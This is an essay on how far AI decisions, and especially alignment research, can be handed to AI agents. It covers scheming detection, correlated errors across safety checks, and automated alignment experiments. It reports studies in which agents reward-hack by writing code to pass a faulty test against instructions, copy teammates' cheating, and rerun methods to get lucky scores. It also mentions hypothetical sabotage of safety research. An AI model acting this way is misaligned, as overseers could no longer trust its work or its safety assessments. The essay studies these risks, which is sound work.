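Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism as an account of justified belief, but argue that reliability is not enough to justify using a model for decisions with serious consequences for people. Those affected must be able to contest a decision, and somebody must be answerable for it. A prisoner who stays in jail because of a risk score cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances, and the model cannot be answerable to anyone. Smart and colleagues therefore want a "moral wrapper" around such models, made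 up of human procedures for challenging and correcting their outputs.

This is a good argument for appeals, but it doesn't require a person to make every initial decision. A court could use a risk score and still let the prisoner present new evidence to a judge with the power to overrule it. Human decisions can fail the same test, such as when a judge follows a hunch and gives no reasons.

Appeals are less useful for design choices. The release of an AI model may affect millions of people, and none of them can undo it by appealing afterwards. They need a chance to object beforehand, through their government or a regulator, and someone who can still stop the release. This is a reason for people to control such releases even if they are not more accurate than AI.

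A similar demand is that someone must answer for the result. A company's directors can take responsibility for a decision they delegated, just as an airline answers for its autopilots. But a signature adds little if the person signing has no time to read the evidence, can't refuse, or trusts the tool too readily (automation bias). That person may then take the blame for an error they had no real chance to prevent.

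### When AI studies the safety of AI

AI developers already face these questions in alignment research, where researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI agents can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. Developers may eventually let agents do most of the research, including assessing whether the next model is safe.

The UK AI Security Institute's warning about this plan comes from Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a chain of AI agents in which each generation helps people assess the next. The aim is an accurate estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. To make their case harder, they assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves. Their argument runs roughly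 like this:

1. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, because they can't safely give a powerful agent the chance to do serious harm and see what it does.
2. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about real use.
3. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements, so their own research will contain errors, and so will the work of agents that learn from their feedback.
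4. The agents' errors are likely to be harder to spot than people's.
5. If the errors make a dangerous agent look safe, developers may release it before they discover the mistake.

People have often made the third kind of error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, although they had no good evidence for it. They eventually gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct the mistake because a false theory of light did no damage in the meantime, but an AI developer who makes this kind of error might not get a second chance.

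Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth step. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might, for example, name the file for a secret test "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

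These reasons are plausible, but they do not show how often reviewers miss each kind of error. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help measure this. One team would tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them using other agents.

### Ten checks that share a mistake

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every piece of research behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same false theory of how agents behave, they may all be wrong.

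Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw. The developer runs ten checks, and the model passes them all. Each check would miss the flaw about half the time, and a model without the flaw always passes. The table compares three ways the checks might be related. In the middle row, there is a 10% chance that all ten checks rely on the same false assumption and all miss the flaw. Otherwise, their errors are independent.

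| How the checks are related | Chance that all ten miss the flaw | Chance of a flaw after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% chance of a shared false assumption | 10% | 1.1% |
| Identical | 50% | 5.3% |

Someone who wrongly treated the checks in the middle row as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 100. Ten more checks based on the same assumption would hardly help. Testing the assumption, or finding a check that doesn't depend on it, would be better.

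Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, and AI agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round.

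At that point the shared record was still empty, so the agents could not have been copying each other. The increase came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence and an empty record, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. In the study's later experiments, cheating did spread. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

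A single sentence or a teammate's success changed what many of these agents did, even though nobody told them to sabotage anything. A developer who used such a team to check a new model couldn't count each agent's approval as separate evidence. However, the agents were working on coding problems with a deliberately faulty test, so the percentages do not show how often agents would cheat in real safety research.

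Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make agents better at tasks that people judge badly. One is to train them on similar tasks with known answers. For example, agents could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that they would then be good at designing new ones. But the developer would still need a way to check whether the skill had carried over. The other is to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably, for instance by having two AIs debate it. People would then have to combine the answers, and current methods for doing so work poorly when the answers share mistakes.

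### What automated researchers can already do

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small language models. The problems included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

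For each problem, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them out. The agents had up to 48 hours, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program scored the results on three to five tests. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one test, so agents couldn't succeed by fixing only part of a problem. One more test for each problem was hidden from the agents.

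The agents' top-scoring method improved the model's result on the hidden test for all ten problems. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models with these methods applied nearly always did better than the original models.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours and covered seven of the ten problems. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

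This comparison favours the agents in two ways. The agents could learn from failed attempts, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest between people and AI.

The check for side effects was also quite weak. The new methods made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These drops still passed the check because the test was too small to distinguish them confidently from chance.

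The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the team reported. The agents shared a forum, and in a single comparison they did worse without it. But cheating can also spread through a forum, so developers may have to accept some risk of shared errors in return for faster progress.

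In a more ambitious test, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a safety audit. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. This suggests that a model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least when people have already chosen what to measure.

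None of this refutes Bowkis and colleagues, who worry about work that nobody can score reliably. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to such work. Their experiment is strong evidence for letting agents search for methods when good tests exist. But people chose the ten problems and the tests, and those choices determined what the agents trained the models to do. If no test covers a new kind of failure, the agents have nothing to optimise, and a high score may make everyone overconfident.

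### The cost of keeping people in charge

Human decisions can do harm by being slow. Suppose a medical tool would prevent ten deaths a month, and a review delays its release by six months. The delay leads to 60 deaths. If the review has a 5% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 1,000 people, it saves 50 lives on average, so it does more harm than good. With a 10% chance, it would save 100 lives on average, which would justify the delay.

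Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) gives the main argument from speed for letting AI do safety research. AI may soon improve its own capabilities very quickly. If only people can work on making it safe, they may not finish in time, because they are slow and few. Carlsmith therefore wants AI that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building such AI should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and the AI would help with the rest of the work.

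He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Agents could do a great deal of this research, and some of it would improve the methods for evaluating more conceptual research, which people can often check only by thinking about it. People could stay in control by examining the agents' results as they came in and stepping in when they found a problem.

The argument is persuasive if AI will advance quickly whatever safety researchers do. It is weaker if governments or companies can slow that progress, and Carlsmith agrees that holding back more powerful systems remains extremely important. He also lists many ways the plan could fail. For example, agents could deliberately sabotage the research, or there could be too little time and money even if the agents are good enough.

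Developers would need to know when an agent is ready for this work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the alignment researchers consulted for the article knew of no public test of readiness, and that there is no agreement on what would be good enough. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, hopes to build a model that people can trust more than themselves to do alignment research. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute disputes such optimism, arguing that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence of how a more capable model would behave when working independently.

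People can also go wrong for a long time without AI. Transformer describes a 2006 paper that supported a leading theory of Alzheimer's disease and contained clear evidence of fraud. Scientists cited the theory thousands of times, and it guided research for nearly 20 years, possibly in the wrong direction. Transformer warns that AI research could drift off course in months instead of decades, but the case also shows that human control doesn't guarantee that researchers will avoid shared mistakes.

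### Rules that reserve decisions for people

Some organisations already limit what they delegate. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in aviation. The guidance covered software that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more advanced automation for later. The agency also asked makers to define the conditions in which a learned component would operate, so that they could test it under those conditions.

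Microsoft has drafted rules for the behaviour of its models. According to a September 2026 report in THE Journal, an education technology magazine, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than get round a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Such rules could make it easier to stop a model after someone notices a problem, but they wouldn't help people notice the kind of errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

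In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much control people should give up, as Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Axios reported that some people at Anthropic think highly advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

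The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of control. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) reports that Amodei of Anthropic accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. All four men publicly opposed giving up human control, but this leaves open which decisions people should keep.

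Castro points out that Amodei's comments separate two questions: whether machines should govern people, and whether they should do more of the work and decision-making that people do now. The distinction is clear enough when an AI drives a car, but less clear when it helps to design another AI. In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the ten problems, and the agents looked for ways to fix them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to invent the measures of success as well. An agent that chose those measures would be deciding what later models should aim at.
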